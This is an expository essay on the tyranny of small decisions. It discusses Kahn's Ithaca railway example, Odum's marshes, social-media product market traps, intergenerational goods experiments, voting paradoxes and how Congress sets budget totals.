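# Deciding the aggregate directly as a remedy for the tyranny of small decisions

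## How small decisions add up to an outcome nobody chose

The tyranny of small decisions is a pattern in which many people each make a small, sensible choice, and the choices together produce a result that the same people might have rejected if they had been asked to decide on it directly. In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the Cornell economist Alfred E. Kahn (1966) described an example from Ithaca, New York, where he taught. In the 1950s, passenger trains were Ithaca's only reliable link with the outside world in all weather. They were also slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus whenever they could. Ticket sales fell short of what the railway needed, and the company closed the line in May 1959, as Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts. The commuters expressed dismay at losing it.

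One group of remedies does let people decide on the overall result. A legislature, town or union makes a single binding decision about the total, and people continue to make small choices within that limit. A precise account of what went wrong in Ithaca can help show when this might work.

### Kahn's claim and the evidence for it

Suppose that 100 consumers each choose x, and the market responds by delivering X, which is 100 times x. In a passage that Futility Closet quotes, Kahn wrote that it does not follow that these consumers would have voted for X if asked about it directly. His claim is narrower than the word "tyranny" suggests, because he left open whether they would have voted for or against X. Experimenters have since tested whether people do answer differently when asked about a total. In Kahn's phrase, the consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which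 he chooses.

Kahn was arguing against a familiar defence of markets. The encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty* describes its first two steps, which are that consumers know best what they want and that market demand therefore best reflects those wants. The article itself calls the close association between consumer sovereignty and free markets misleading. Kahn's argument disputes the second step without questioning the first. An Ithaca resident could know that she wanted the trains to exist and still have no way to express that through what she bought, because the railway sold only trips.

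The trains were valuable even to people who were not on them. The airline and the bus company took the traffic in good conditions and left the railway to fill in when conditions were bad, so the railway was partly a standby service, which it could not charge for. Travellers and the railway also made decisions on different timescales. A traveller decided about one journey, while the railway considered thousands of journeys together and made one more or less final decision about whether to run passenger trains. No single drive to Syracuse put the line at risk, so it would have been odd for the driver to worry about it. But Kahn argued that every choice of the car over the train was also a small vote to remove the train from later choices, and people cast those votes assuming the train would still be there.

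In his textbook *The Economics of Regulation*, Kahn proposed a test in which each resident asks himself how much he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train service available. To the extent that the pledge exceeds what he actually spent on tickets, the loss of the trains was a market failure.

An invented example shows how the test works and where it needs a supplement. The passenger service costs $100,000 a year to run, and 2,000 residents spend $30 each on tickets, or $60,000 in all, so the railway closes the line. If each resident would have pledged $60, the town would have paid $120,000 for a service that cost $100,000, and the closure was a mistake. If each would have pledged $40, the pledges still exceed the ticket sales, but they total only $80,000 and the railway was right to close the line. If R is revenue, C is cost and W is the sum of the pledges, the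 market gets the line's survival wrong only when R < C < W. The railway can tell from low ticket sales that R is below C, but it learns very little about W from them.

The evidence that Ithaca was such a case is thin. Kahn tested only himself, by introspection, and reported that he would have pledged more than he spent. Odum (1982) retold the story sixteen years later in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* and said that a majority of the inhabitants favoured keeping the trains, but he cited no poll or pledges.

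Railway directors, as well as travellers, made decisions that affected American passenger trains. A writer in American Heritage charged that directors had tried for at least a generation to end most of their passenger service. The Star-Gazette of Elmira, New York, reported that the state's Public Service Commission had refused to let the New York Central drop four passenger trains from a branch line, and had accused the company of deliberately discouraging passengers in favour of more lucrative freight. This dispute doesn't establish what happened in Ithaca, but it does mean that a fall in ticket sales can reflect one large decision by a railway's directors as well as many small ones by travellers. Anyone who wants to call a lost service a case of Kahn's problem has to rule out such a decision first.

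Kahn was not opposed to markets. In the late 1970s he chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that regulated American airlines, and led its gradual dissolution. In *A Grateful Response and Supplement*, Kahn (2008) defended even the crowded cabins that followed, because regulation had denied travellers of modest means the choice of lower fares over comfort. But he remained ambivalent about rules that require bus, cable and telephone companies to serve everyone at all hours, which bear closely on the Ithaca question. Individual purchases work well for deciding how much legroom to buy, but poorly for deciding whether a service will exist at all.

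### Marshes, canals and the trouble with higher levels

William Odum, an ecologist at the University of Virginia, extended the argument from markets to land and water. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Nobody planned this. People converted hundreds of small tracts, one at a time, and no public body ever considered how much marsh the coast should keep. Odum wrote that the public would probably have supported preservation.

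Small decisions also damaged the Florida Everglades. Each added a drainage canal, a road, a retirement village or a well for Miami's drinking water. Nobody chose to cut the yearly flow of surface water into the national park, worsen droughts there or encourage unnaturally hot fires, but all of these things happened. Odum could not see how anyone would reverse them. He also attributed the smog in Los Angeles in the 1940s and 1950s to thousands of decisions to add one more factory or one more family car.

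The marshes differ from the trains in who bears the loss, and this matters for the remedy. In Ithaca, the people who regretted losing the trains had themselves chosen to drive. Someone who fills two acres of marsh to build on them gets the building, while most of the loss falls on other people, so he might well have voted for the outcome. Nobody chose the loss of the marshes in the sense that nobody decided on the total, but some people may not have regretted it.

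Ideally, Odum wrote, a society has nested levels of decision-making, and experts at the highest levels set rules that constrain choices at lower ones. In practice, the big decision emerges after the fact from many small ones, and the higher levels never address it. As a remedy, he suggested strengthening the upper levels, including the Department of the Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency.

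Odum had little faith in his own suggestion. He observed that these agencies were not always efficient and got so caught up in red tape that they left decisions to lower levels by default. Politicians and planners found it easier and safer to rule on a single tract of land than to attempt a plan for a whole region. Scientists, too, built careers on short-term problems and pieces of systems. Odum put some hope in training people to see whole systems, but he called the prospects "not encouraging".

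Kahn's board had authority over a whole industry, but it spent its time on questions such as whether an air taxi should be allowed to acquire a fifty-seat plane, or whether an airline should be allowed to refund skiers if there was no snow. A high-level office can still make small decisions, so moving a choice upward achieves little unless the question also changes, from what to do with the next tract of marsh to how many acres of marsh the coast should keep.

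### The neglected cost and the unasked question

Small, locally owned shops have closed across the United States, and people are generally dissatisfied with the closures, as Novak noted in *Buy Locally?* (2016). Suppose a town of 1,000 households has a street of such shops, and a big discount store has just opened outside it. Each household would save $200 a year by moving its shopping to the store, but each also values a lively street at $300 a year. Every household that leaves the street reduces its value to everyone by one thousandth of that $300.

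A small decision is a choice by one person, firm or office whose effect on the overall outcome is too slight for the chooser to weigh, such as where one household shops. The aggregate is the overall outcome that many small decisions produce together, in this case the share of the town's spending that goes to the street. A household that leaves the street saves $200 but lowers the street's value to every household, including itself, by 30 cents. The loss to its 999 neighbours, $299.70 in all, is an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the chooser. Each household does better by leaving whatever the others do, but once all 1,000 have left, each has gained $200 and lost $300. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each does best by one action, yet all would be better off if nobody took it.

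Each household in this town neglects the harm its decision does to its neighbours, and nobody ever asks the residents as a group whether they want the street. Accounts of small decisions often fail to distinguish these two problems.

Either fault can occur without the other. A factory owner who knowingly fouls a river ignores the harm to others in one large decision. The unasked question would occur alone if the Ithaca railway had only one passenger, who drove every fine morning and one day found the trains gone. She would have harmed only herself. Each morning she compared the car with the train for that day, but she never compared life with trains to life without them. A far-sighted passenger would have foreseen the loss and bought more tickets. In a town of thousands, even far-sighted people have no reason to do so, because one person's tickets will not save the line. There, the neglected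 harm to others makes foresight useless, which is why the two faults are hard to tell apart in real cases.

Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a summary of Kahn's article, makes a similar distinction. It lists external costs among the causes, but gives more weight to how purchases change tastes and the conditions for later purchases, until desirable alternatives disappear permanently. As cars and aircraft drew passengers away, railways found it harder to attract capital and competent managers. The trains got worse, so driving became the sensible choice for people who might once have preferred the train. Drivers can keep preferring the car even as congestion grows, if the trains decline faster. Travellers choose correctly among the options available at each step, but have fewer options over time.

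The same summary contains a thought experiment about how people would have responded, 75 years earlier, if a visitor from space had offered them a vehicle with the power of 200 horses in exchange for 40,000 deaths a year, global warming, decaying inner cities, endless commuting and sprawl. It shows what it would mean to face the total at once. It is weak evidence of how people would have voted, because it itemises the harms but passes quickly over a century's worth of benefits, and nobody at the time could have listed either.

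Economists usually address an externality with a tax, and a tax could work very well in the town of 1,000 households. If each departing household were charged $299.70, a typical household would no longer gain by leaving. A household that would save $400 at the discount store would still pay the charge and leave, and it should, because its gain is larger than everyone's combined loss. The town would not need a committee to judge who has a good reason to leave.

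But the official who sets the charge must first know that the street is worth $300 a year to each household. A tax therefore still requires someone to judge the value of the whole street, though it may be an official who does so on the town's behalf and out of public view. If he guesses low and sets the charge at $150, every household still leaves, and the town collects $150,000 a year but loses the street. The Ithaca trains would have been even harder to protect with a tax. An extra car journey did no harm to the service until one tipped the company into closing it, so nobody could have worked out the right charge without first valuing the whole line. A tax corrects the neglected cost, but it does not set the aggregate or require anyone to ask the people concerned what they want it to be.

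An aggregate decision is one explicit collective decision that fixes or limits the aggregate and binds the people whose choices make it up. If the town votes on a rule that keeps everyone's shopping on the street, each voter compares $300 with $200, knowing that the rule would apply to everyone else too. Shoppers deciding individually never had that choice. A binding rule also deals with the neglected cost, because no household can save money at its neighbours' expense.

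When the aggregate is decided directly, a household that would gain $400 by leaving has to stay unless the rule lets it buy its way out, whereas a tax would have let it leave. A vote also counts only the people who take part, so Ithaca's residents could have voted on their trains without considering the next town along the line. The boundary between a direct decision and a tax is not sharp, though. A legislature that first settles the total it wants and then picks a tax rate to reach it has made an aggregate decision and uses the tax to enforce it.

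Living Economics holds that the market offers people only small decisions and that only government can offer them big ones, though special interests and lack of foresight often prevent it. Governments have still made such decisions, as have employers and unions. They have used caps on totals, bans, zoning, collective agreements, reviews of whole programmes, precommitments that rule out or penalise a later choice, and sunset clauses that end a law unless legislators renew it.

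## When a vote on the total differs from the sum of individual choices

### What counts as an aggregate decision

An aggregate decision must be about the total, such as the acreage of all the marsh along a coast. It must be explicit, so that people can say when it was made and what it settled, and it must bind everyone whose choices make up the total. It must also be collective, which means that the people concerned make it themselves or through a body that acts for them. The Ithaca railway's decision to close its line was explicit, covered the whole service and bound every traveller, but it was not collective, because the railway acted as a company looking after its revenue.

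Milder remedies fail at least one test. In the town with the shopping street, an information campaign could tell every household exactly what the street is worth. Each household would then learn that leaving saves it $200 and costs it 30 cents, and would leave. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but not the options or prices. A sign reminding drivers to try the street first might keep some of them there, but the town would not have decided how much of its shopping should stay. A voluntary pledge can come closer, because the signatories may openly agree on a total, but it binds only those who sign, and each household does best if its neighbours sign and it does not. A tax binds everyone, but it does not fix the total unless legislators have already chosen one.

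These remedies are sometimes better than a binding decision. If households were leaving because they had overestimated what the discount store would save them, a leaflet would solve the problem without coercing anyone. A binding decision is worth making only if well-informed people would answer a question about the total differently from the way they act individually. Experiments with money at stake have tested whether they do.

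### Quitting alone and everyone quitting

Economists often measure what a product is worth to someone by how much she would have to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, objected that this measure holds everyone else's consumption fixed. Giving up a popular product while others keep it may be much worse for a person than if nobody had it.

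Write u(1, X) for the value a person gets from using a product when a fraction X of other people use it, u(0, X) for the value of going without it while they use it, and p for its price. Set u(0, 0), the value of a world where nobody has it, at zero. For someone who uses the product, Bursztyn and colleagues defined two measures:

Individual consumer surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, X)

Product market surplus = u(1, X) − p − u(0, 0) = u(1, X) − p

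The formulas differ only in the last term, which is the alternative to using the product. Individual consumer surplus compares using the product with being the only person without it, while product market surplus compares using it with the product not existing.

Suppose a student uses a free app that everyone on her campus uses. The app wastes her evenings, and she is $10 worse off than if nobody had it, so u(1, X) = −10. If she alone deleted it, she would miss invitations and be $40 worse off than if nobody had it, so u(0, X) = −40. Her individual consumer surplus is −10 − (−40) = $30, but her product market surplus is −$10. She would turn down $25 to quit by herself but pay up to $10 to have everyone quit, and both choices would be in her interest. If she were no worse off as the only person without the app than if nobody had it, u(0, X) would be zero and the two measures would be equal,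 so her own choice would reliably show whether she preferred that the app exist.

A product market trap is a market in which active users of a product would prefer that it did not exist. People can be in one even with perfect information and self-control, so giving them more information would not get them out. *Non-User Externalities* (Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this trap from pollution. People left out of an app can escape the harm by joining, whereas someone who breathes factory smoke cannot escape it by opening a factory. Each person who joins can make things worse for those who remain outside, and so push more of them to join.

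### What students would pay to have a platform closed

To test whether real users are in this position, Bursztyn and colleagues ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They told the students that they would pay people to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks and would check profiles and screenshots of app use. Each student chose repeatedly between keeping the account and giving it up for a stated sum, until her answers narrowed her price to a $20 range. A computer would draw the real offer at random, and a student would receive it only if it was above the price she had accepted. Exaggerating her price could not raise the offer and might lose her a deal she wanted.

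The students answered in three steps. First, they said how much they would need to be paid to leave the platform while everyone else stayed. They then answered again, supposing that the researchers had asked every participating student at their university to leave for payment. Finally, they chose between having all the participating students, themselves included, deactivate and having them all stay. They first made this choice with no payment involved, and later offers established how much each student would pay for the shutdown or need to be paid to accept it. The averages for active users were as follows.

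| Platform | Demanded to quit alone | Demanded to quit when researchers ask everyone | Offered to have everyone quit | Users willing to pay for everyone to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $55 | $39 | $24 | 60% |
| Instagram | $47 | $37 | $6 | 46% |

On average, then, users wanted about $50 to leave on their own and would have paid to make everyone leave. The middle column shows that even when the others had an offer to leave, the average TikTok user wanted $39 to stay away. A pledge among students would therefore tend to fail, because someone who had helped to empty the platform would be tempted to return. Bursztyn and colleagues similarly inferred that a way to coordinate people might not be enough to end the trap.

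The Instagram results also show that a vote and an average can disagree. In the single choice without payment, which is the closest thing in the experiment to a ballot, a majority of the TikTok users would have closed TikTok, but 54% of the Instagram users would have kept Instagram, even though the average user would have paid to be rid of it. Those who wanted it gone felt more strongly, which affects the average but not a vote in which everyone counts equally.

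Students might have answered as they did out of a general dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked a separate group the same questions about Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze, which do little harm to people who go without them. These students also valued the apps less when the question was about everyone, so general dislike may account for part of the gap. But the value stayed well above zero, and the drop was significantly smaller than for Instagram. When the researchers asked users who would prefer a world without Instagram why they still used it, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out. Among the corresponding TikTok users, 40% mentioned this fear and 33% mentioned addiction, which can occur whether or not other people use the app.

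The size of these effects is uncertain, mainly because of who took part. Of the users the researchers approached, 57% of those on TikTok and 46% of those on Instagram agreed to join. Among the Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed said they would prefer to live in a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused, so the experiment probably overstates how many students are in a trap.

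The mass shutdown also never took place, because it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers did not achieve this anywhere. They conceded that their instructions "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a shutdown at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less supportive of it, so disbelief probably did not produce the result.

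Another difference is that a legislature closing a platform would compensate nobody, whereas the researchers promised to pay every other student whatever that student needed to accept the shutdown. A voter who cared about the outvoted users might therefore decide differently on a real ban.

Answers also depend on which total people have in mind. Among TikTok users, 60% chose a four-week shutdown for students at their university, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, the figures were 46% and 57%. Some of the difference may arise because the first choice had money attached and the second was a survey question, but a temporary shutdown at one university is also different from a world without the platform. A vote for the first is therefore poor evidence of how the same people would vote on the second.

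The American Economic Review published the experiment in December 2025. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) repeated the TikTok averages unchanged in a policy summary, *Product market traps in social media*. They argued that the findings support taxes and restrictions on social media, but they put most weight on regulating design features that make life worse for people without an account. Such a rule would raise u(0, X) in the notation above, so students could leave one at a time if they wanted to, and nobody would need to set the total number of users.

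### A vote on how much to take

The students gave their views on a collective decision that nobody carried out. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) had people make collective decisions that took effect, using the Intergenerational Goods Game. Five players, who form a "generation", share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20 units for money. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for another five players. If they take more, it stays empty and every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows. A fair share is 10 units, and the researchers counted anyone who took 10 or fewer as a cooperator.

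When each player decided individually, 68% cooperated, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a full pool. Two pools were full in the third generation and none in the fourth. In another 20 games, Hauser and colleagues had each player propose an amount, then gave all five players the median of their proposals. All 20 pools survived until their games ended.

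The vote worked in two ways, and rough arithmetic shows why both were necessary. Suppose every cooperator takes 10 units and everyone else takes 20. Without a vote, a single defector brings the total to 60 and empties the pool, so all five players must cooperate. If 68% of people are cooperators and groups form at random, all five will be cooperators about 15% of the time. Under the median rule, three cooperators are enough, so the same people would save the pool about 81% of the time.

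That is a large improvement, but a pool with an 81% chance of surviving each generation has only about a 4% chance of lasting 15 generations. The vote also changed what people chose. Many people are conditional cooperators, who will hold back if others do but don't want to make a pointless sacrifice. Under a binding vote, nobody can end up with 10 units while a neighbour takes 20. The share of cooperators rose to 88%, and at that level the pool has an almost 99% chance of surviving each generation and about an 80% chance of lasting 15. When Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by recombining their players' decisions, 84% of the pools lasted that long.

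Hauser and colleagues then tested a vote that did not bind everyone. Three players were subject to the median of their own three proposals, while the other two took what they liked. In the simulations, only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations. If both free players take 20 units, the other three can save the pool only by limiting themselves to 3 units each, and players who foresee this have little reason to hold back. Hauser and colleagues compared the arrangement to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty they described as only partially binding. Exempting two of the five players undid nearly all the vote's benefit, which is why an aggregate decision has to bind everyone whose choices make up the total.

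The game is a harder case than the town with the shopping street. In the town, even a selfish household would vote for a rule that kept everyone shopping on the street, because it would be $100 a year better off. In the game, all the benefits of restraint go to later groups, so a selfish player would vote to take 20 units. Odum's marshes resemble the game for anyone who profits from building on them and will not live with the loss. In such cases, a vote lets a well-meaning majority restrain a minority, but it does not help if most voters do not care about the people who bear the loss.

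### Replications and a failure

The main result has held up. Camerer (2018) tried to reproduce it, along with other results, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as successful in its entry *Cooperating with the future*. Hauser also worked on a later version with a stricter threshold of 40 units, reported in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023). Groups replenished the pool 16.7% of the time without a vote and 87.5% of the time with one. When players knew only that the threshold lay between 30 and 50, the figures were 23.1% and 84.6%. People can therefore agree on a safe total without knowing the exact threshold, at least when they know its range.

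Balmford and colleagues also separated the effect of the median rule from the effect of voting on people's choices. They applied the median rule afterwards to the decisions of people who had played without a vote. With a known threshold, this raised the simulated success rate only from 19.1% to 32.8%, while real voting raised it to 90.3%. Most of the benefit came from people choosing differently because they knew that the result would bind everyone. With an uncertain threshold, the median rule had a larger effect by itself, raising the rate from 8.1% to 55.8%, and real voting raised it to 78.3%.

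If people take too much because they distrust each other, they should take less when they decide alone. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, compared generations of three players, who decided separately, with generations of one. About 97% of the lone players left enough for the next generation, even though it cost them money. Among players in groups of three, between 70% and 76% took no more than their fair share. A lone player decides the total directly, since nobody else in her generation takes anything. Putterman (2014), in *A caring majority secures the future*, had read the original experiment as showing that people sacrifice for the future only when majority rule curbs free-riders. The lone players' choices suggest that people are already willing to sacrifice, and that the vote keeps other people's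 choices from undermining that willingness.

*Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (Katsuki and Hizen, 2020) describes an experiment in which voting failed to solve the dilemma. Groups of three Japanese students voted between 3,600 yen for themselves and a sustainable option worth 2,700 yen. Each time a group chose the larger sum, the amounts offered to every later group fell by 900 yen. The researchers used the students' votes to simulate sequences of six groups, and in about 90% of the sequences at most one group chose the sustainable option. Giving every voter a second vote to cast on behalf of later groups reduced that figure only to about 69%.

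One especially important difference between the two games seems to be that a group that took too much from Hauser's pool destroyed it, whereas a selfish group in Japan left its successors somewhat poorer. People may show less restraint when the damage is gradual than when it is sudden and total, in which case the majority itself will choose to take too much. This is a problem for voting on the total, because many of the losses that small decisions cause, such as the shrinking of a coast's marshes, are gradual.

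### What a laboratory vote leaves out

Hauser and colleagues recruited Americans through an online labour market and offered them a bonus of up to $1. The software carried out each vote perfectly, so nobody had to catch or punish cheats. All five players had the same claim on the pool, so an equal share was the obvious compromise. Owners in a real fishing fleet have boats of different sizes and debts to pay, so a limit that one hardly notices could ruin another.

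The players also voted on the number themselves, whereas Balmford and colleagues point to other research in which cooperation fell when elected representatives decided for people. In a comparison of 128 countries, Hauser and colleagues did find that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, but this correlation cannot show that binding votes are the reason.

In their supplementary discussion, they acknowledged that real future generations include our own relatives, will probably be richer than we are, and may have technology that repairs some of the damage. Kinship should make voters more generous, but future wealth and technology complicate the question of what they ought to vote for. In the game, everyone knew that leaving half the pool was best for all the generations together, and the only difficulty was getting people to do it. Voters setting a catch limit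 or a city's boundary must first work out the right total.

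## How a vote on the total can itself go wrong

The case for deciding the aggregate directly assumes that a vote on the whole reveals what people want. Voting theorists have found that a group whose members hold clear, steady opinions can reach opposite results depending on whether it votes on the whole or on the parts. So a vote on the total may be no better a guide to what people want than the small decisions it replaces.

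### Three projects and five voters

Suppose a town of five voters is considering a road, a library and a swimming pool. In the table, X means "build it" and Y means "don't". The last column shows how each voter would vote if the only options were to build all three or none, and each chose the option that matched most of their views.

| Voter | Road | Library | Pool | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
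| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

The town builds nothing if it votes on each project separately, but builds all three if it votes on the package. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, named after the political writer Moisei Ostrogorski. In *Voting paradoxes and referenda*, X and Y are political parties, and the electorate consists of three groups of 20% each and a fourth of 40%. A party can therefore win an election even though most voters prefer its rival on every issue.

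The town could also vote on how many projects to build. Three voters want two projects and two voters want none, so the median answer is two. The same opinions have now produced totals of zero, three and two.

The paradox does not show whether it is better to vote on the whole or on the parts. Separate votes match more of the opinions in the table, since nine of the 15 are Y, but the package vote satisfies more people, since three of the five get most of what they want. Choosing between these results requires knowing how strongly people feel, which neither ballot measures. If voter 1 hated the pool more than he wanted the road and the library together, he would switch sides and the package would lose.

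But the paradox weakens the premise that a vote on the whole reveals a will that already existed. *Complexities of Majority Voting* explains that with two or more issues, there are likely to be several overlapping majorities, and there may be no single majority that agrees on everything.

### A result that nobody voted for

Now suppose voters 4 and 5 move away. Two of the remaining three voters want each project, so separate votes approve all three, although nobody voted for all three. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when people vote on three yes-or-no propositions, the winning combination of answers, out of eight possible, can be the one that the fewest voters chose. In a real case from California that Brams and colleagues analysed, no voter was on the winning side of every proposition.

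A combination that nobody chose can still be a good compromise. If the three voters care equally about every project, each gets the two he wanted and one he didn't, and no other combination would beat this one in a head-to-head vote. But suppose each project costs every voter $70 in tax, and is worth $100 to each of the two who want it and nothing to the third. Each voter gains $30 from each project he supports, so all three projects pass. Everyone then receives $200 in benefits and pays $210 in tax. Given a choice between all three projects and none, every voter would choose none.

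This is the tyranny of small decisions in voting, and in this case the paradox is a reason to vote on the whole directly. Each majority ignores the loss to the person it outvotes, and everyone is outvoted in turn.

Brams and colleagues discussed letting people vote directly on combinations. Under approval voting, voters mark every combination they find acceptable. Under the Borda count, they rank the combinations, and each rank earns points. Either method would let the three voters reject the full set, but the ballot soon becomes unmanageable, because ten propositions allow 1,024 combinations. Voting on the propositions one after another, so that people can respond to earlier results, is easier but less reliable. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* proves that even perfectly rational voters who know each other's preferences can end up with an outcome that all of them rank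 near the bottom. Changing the order of the votes cannot completely prevent this.

### When the reasons and the conclusion disagree

Voters may also have to agree on facts before they can set a limit. Imagine a council of three deciding whether to limit the filling of a marsh. All three agree that the limit is justified only if the marsh is worth more than the buildings that would replace it and landowners would obey the limit. Anna believes both claims. Ben believes only that the marsh is worth more, and Carla believes only that landowners would obey. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority rejects the limit because only Anna accepts both claims.

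Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that it is an instance of a general problem. Roughly, no procedure can guarantee consistent collective judgments on connected questions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, treats the members equally and settles every question by the same rule.

The dilemma doesn't show that either method is better. If the council votes on the limit, it rejects a measure even though each of the grounds for it has majority support. If it votes on the grounds, it imposes a limit that two of its three members oppose. A practical drawback of voting only on the limit is that the result doesn't record members' reasons. Good evidence that landowners would obey would change Ben's vote and the outcome, but nobody could tell that from a two-to-one vote against.

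### Who writes the question

Agenda power is the influence a person gains by choosing which proposals go to a vote and in what order. In the town of five voters, it can determine whether the town builds everything or nothing. A chairman who wants nothing built can start with all three projects and propose dropping them one at a time, and each proposal passes 3–2. A chairman who wants everything built can hold the same votes and then call one more, between nothing and all three projects, and the three projects win 3–2.

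Every package in this town loses to some other package, so the result depends on when the voting stops. Laffond and Laine (2009) studied several versions of this problem, in which majorities on the separate issues add up to an outcome that a majority would reject. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer proved in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* that determining whether any package would beat all the others is computationally hard in general.

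A vote on a single number avoids these cycles if each voter has a favourite figure and likes other figures less the further they are from it. The median voter's favourite then beats any alternative. But Romer and Rosenthal (1978) pointed out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* that this result depends on competition between proposals. If only one body can make a proposal, voters can choose only between its figure and whatever happens if they reject it.

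Suppose the median voter wants a school budget of $10 million, and the budget will be $6 million if the town rejects the school board's proposal. If she cares only about how far the budget is from $10 million, she will accept anything between $6 million and $14 million, so a board that wants to spend as much as possible can propose $13.9 million. If rejection would close the schools, she will accept almost $20 million. The board can get a larger budget when the alternative is worse, and the result will still show majority support for its figure. The median vote in Hauser's experiment avoided this problem because every player made a proposal.

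Agenda power can also help a group reach a decision that its members would block if they voted on each part separately, which is why Congress dealt with military base closures as a single package.

### Does fixing the total first restrain a budget?

Public budgets are a good test of these ideas because a legislature can either approve programmes one by one and add up the cost, or fix the total first and then divide it, which is called top-down budgeting. In *The Annual Expenditure Increment* (1973), the political scientist Wildavsky asked why members of Congress voted for their share of spending increases and then complained about the collective result. The argument about small decisions suggests that a vote on the total would produce a smaller budget.

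Ferejohn and Krehbiel (1987) showed in *The budget process and the size of the budget* that voting on the total sometimes produces a larger budget than voting item by item. An invented three-member legislature illustrates this. The third member is either thrifty or generous, and the figures are the amounts each member wants to spend, in millions of dollars.

| Member | Roads | Schools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
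| A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| C, if thrifty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, if generous | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Assume that the median wins every vote. With the thrifty member, separate votes give $2 million each to roads and schools, for a total of $4 million, while a vote on the total gives $12 million. With the generous member, separate votes give $10 million to each, for a total of $20 million, while a vote on the total still gives $12 million. The sum of the medians can therefore be smaller or larger than the median of the sums.

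Ferejohn and Krehbiel predicted that legislators who understand this would apply the total strictly or loosely depending on which gave them the budget they preferred, and the record of the House of Representatives from 1980 to 1983 generally supported the prediction. When legislators do this, the vote on the total partly reflects the preferences it was supposed to constrain.

In *Sequencing and the Size of the Budget*, Hallerberg and von Hagen (1997) objected that the earlier model left out the main reason people recommend top-down budgeting. Politicians who spend general taxes on their own constituents do not fully consider the cost to everyone else, which economists call a common pool problem. When Hallerberg and von Hagen added such politicians to the model, voting on the total first still did not reduce the budget by itself, because a member who wants a large project for her district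 has an incentive to vote for a total large enough to include it. An agenda setter who could force politicians to face the full tax cost of their decisions did help.

Advocates of top-down budgeting may therefore be crediting the order of the votes with the effects of centralised power. This also complicates comparisons between countries. If a government sets its total first and also has a finance minister strong enough to enforce it, the minister may be the reason for its low deficits. Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of vote order from that of centralised power. *Budget Processes* describes 128 such experiments. Voting theory predicted their results well, and it does not imply that a top-down process always leads to a smaller budget.

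### Fifty years of voting on the American total

The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires Congress to decide the total explicitly. By 15 April each year, the House and Senate are supposed to agree on a budget resolution that sets total spending, revenue and the deficit for at least five years. They divide the spending among committees, and the appropriations committees divide their share among twelve subcommittees, each of which writes one spending bill. A member can object to a bill that exceeds its allocation.

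The resolution constrains Congress less than it seems to, because it is not a law and the objection works only if a member raises it. The House can generally waive the objection by a simple majority and the Senate by three-fifths, so Congress can set aside the limit it set for itself.

In *The First Decade of the Congressional Budget Act*, Kamlet and Mowery (1985) judged the law's effect on priorities and spending growth "modest at best", though it had greatly changed how members debated and planned the budget. Congress later stopped setting the total regularly. It adopted no budget resolution for nine of the fifteen fiscal years from 2010 to 2024, and the six it did adopt were an average of 154 days late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Resolution* (2024). Deciding the total has not made Congress punctual with its regular spending bills either.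 The Pew Research Center found that it had passed all of them on time only four times in nearly five decades, most recently for fiscal 1997.

When Congress does adopt a resolution, it may have a different purpose. A resolution can open the way to reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending laws by a simple majority. Congress agreed to its *Concurrent Resolution on the Budget for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) on 29 April 2026, almost seven months after that fiscal year began. The measure allowed committees to write legislation that would add as much as $140 billion to deficits over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026). In July, the House adopted a resolution for 2027 by 216 votes to 214 as the first step towards a $95 billion package, mostly for the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *GOP budget blueprint adopted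 in House as Senate resists* (2026). Members who voted for these totals were largely voting for the particular spending that the totals made possible.

Congress has also set legal caps on annual appropriations, with automatic cuts if it exceeds them. These caps are closer to a binding decision on the total, but Congress periodically revised the ones it set for 2012 to 2021.

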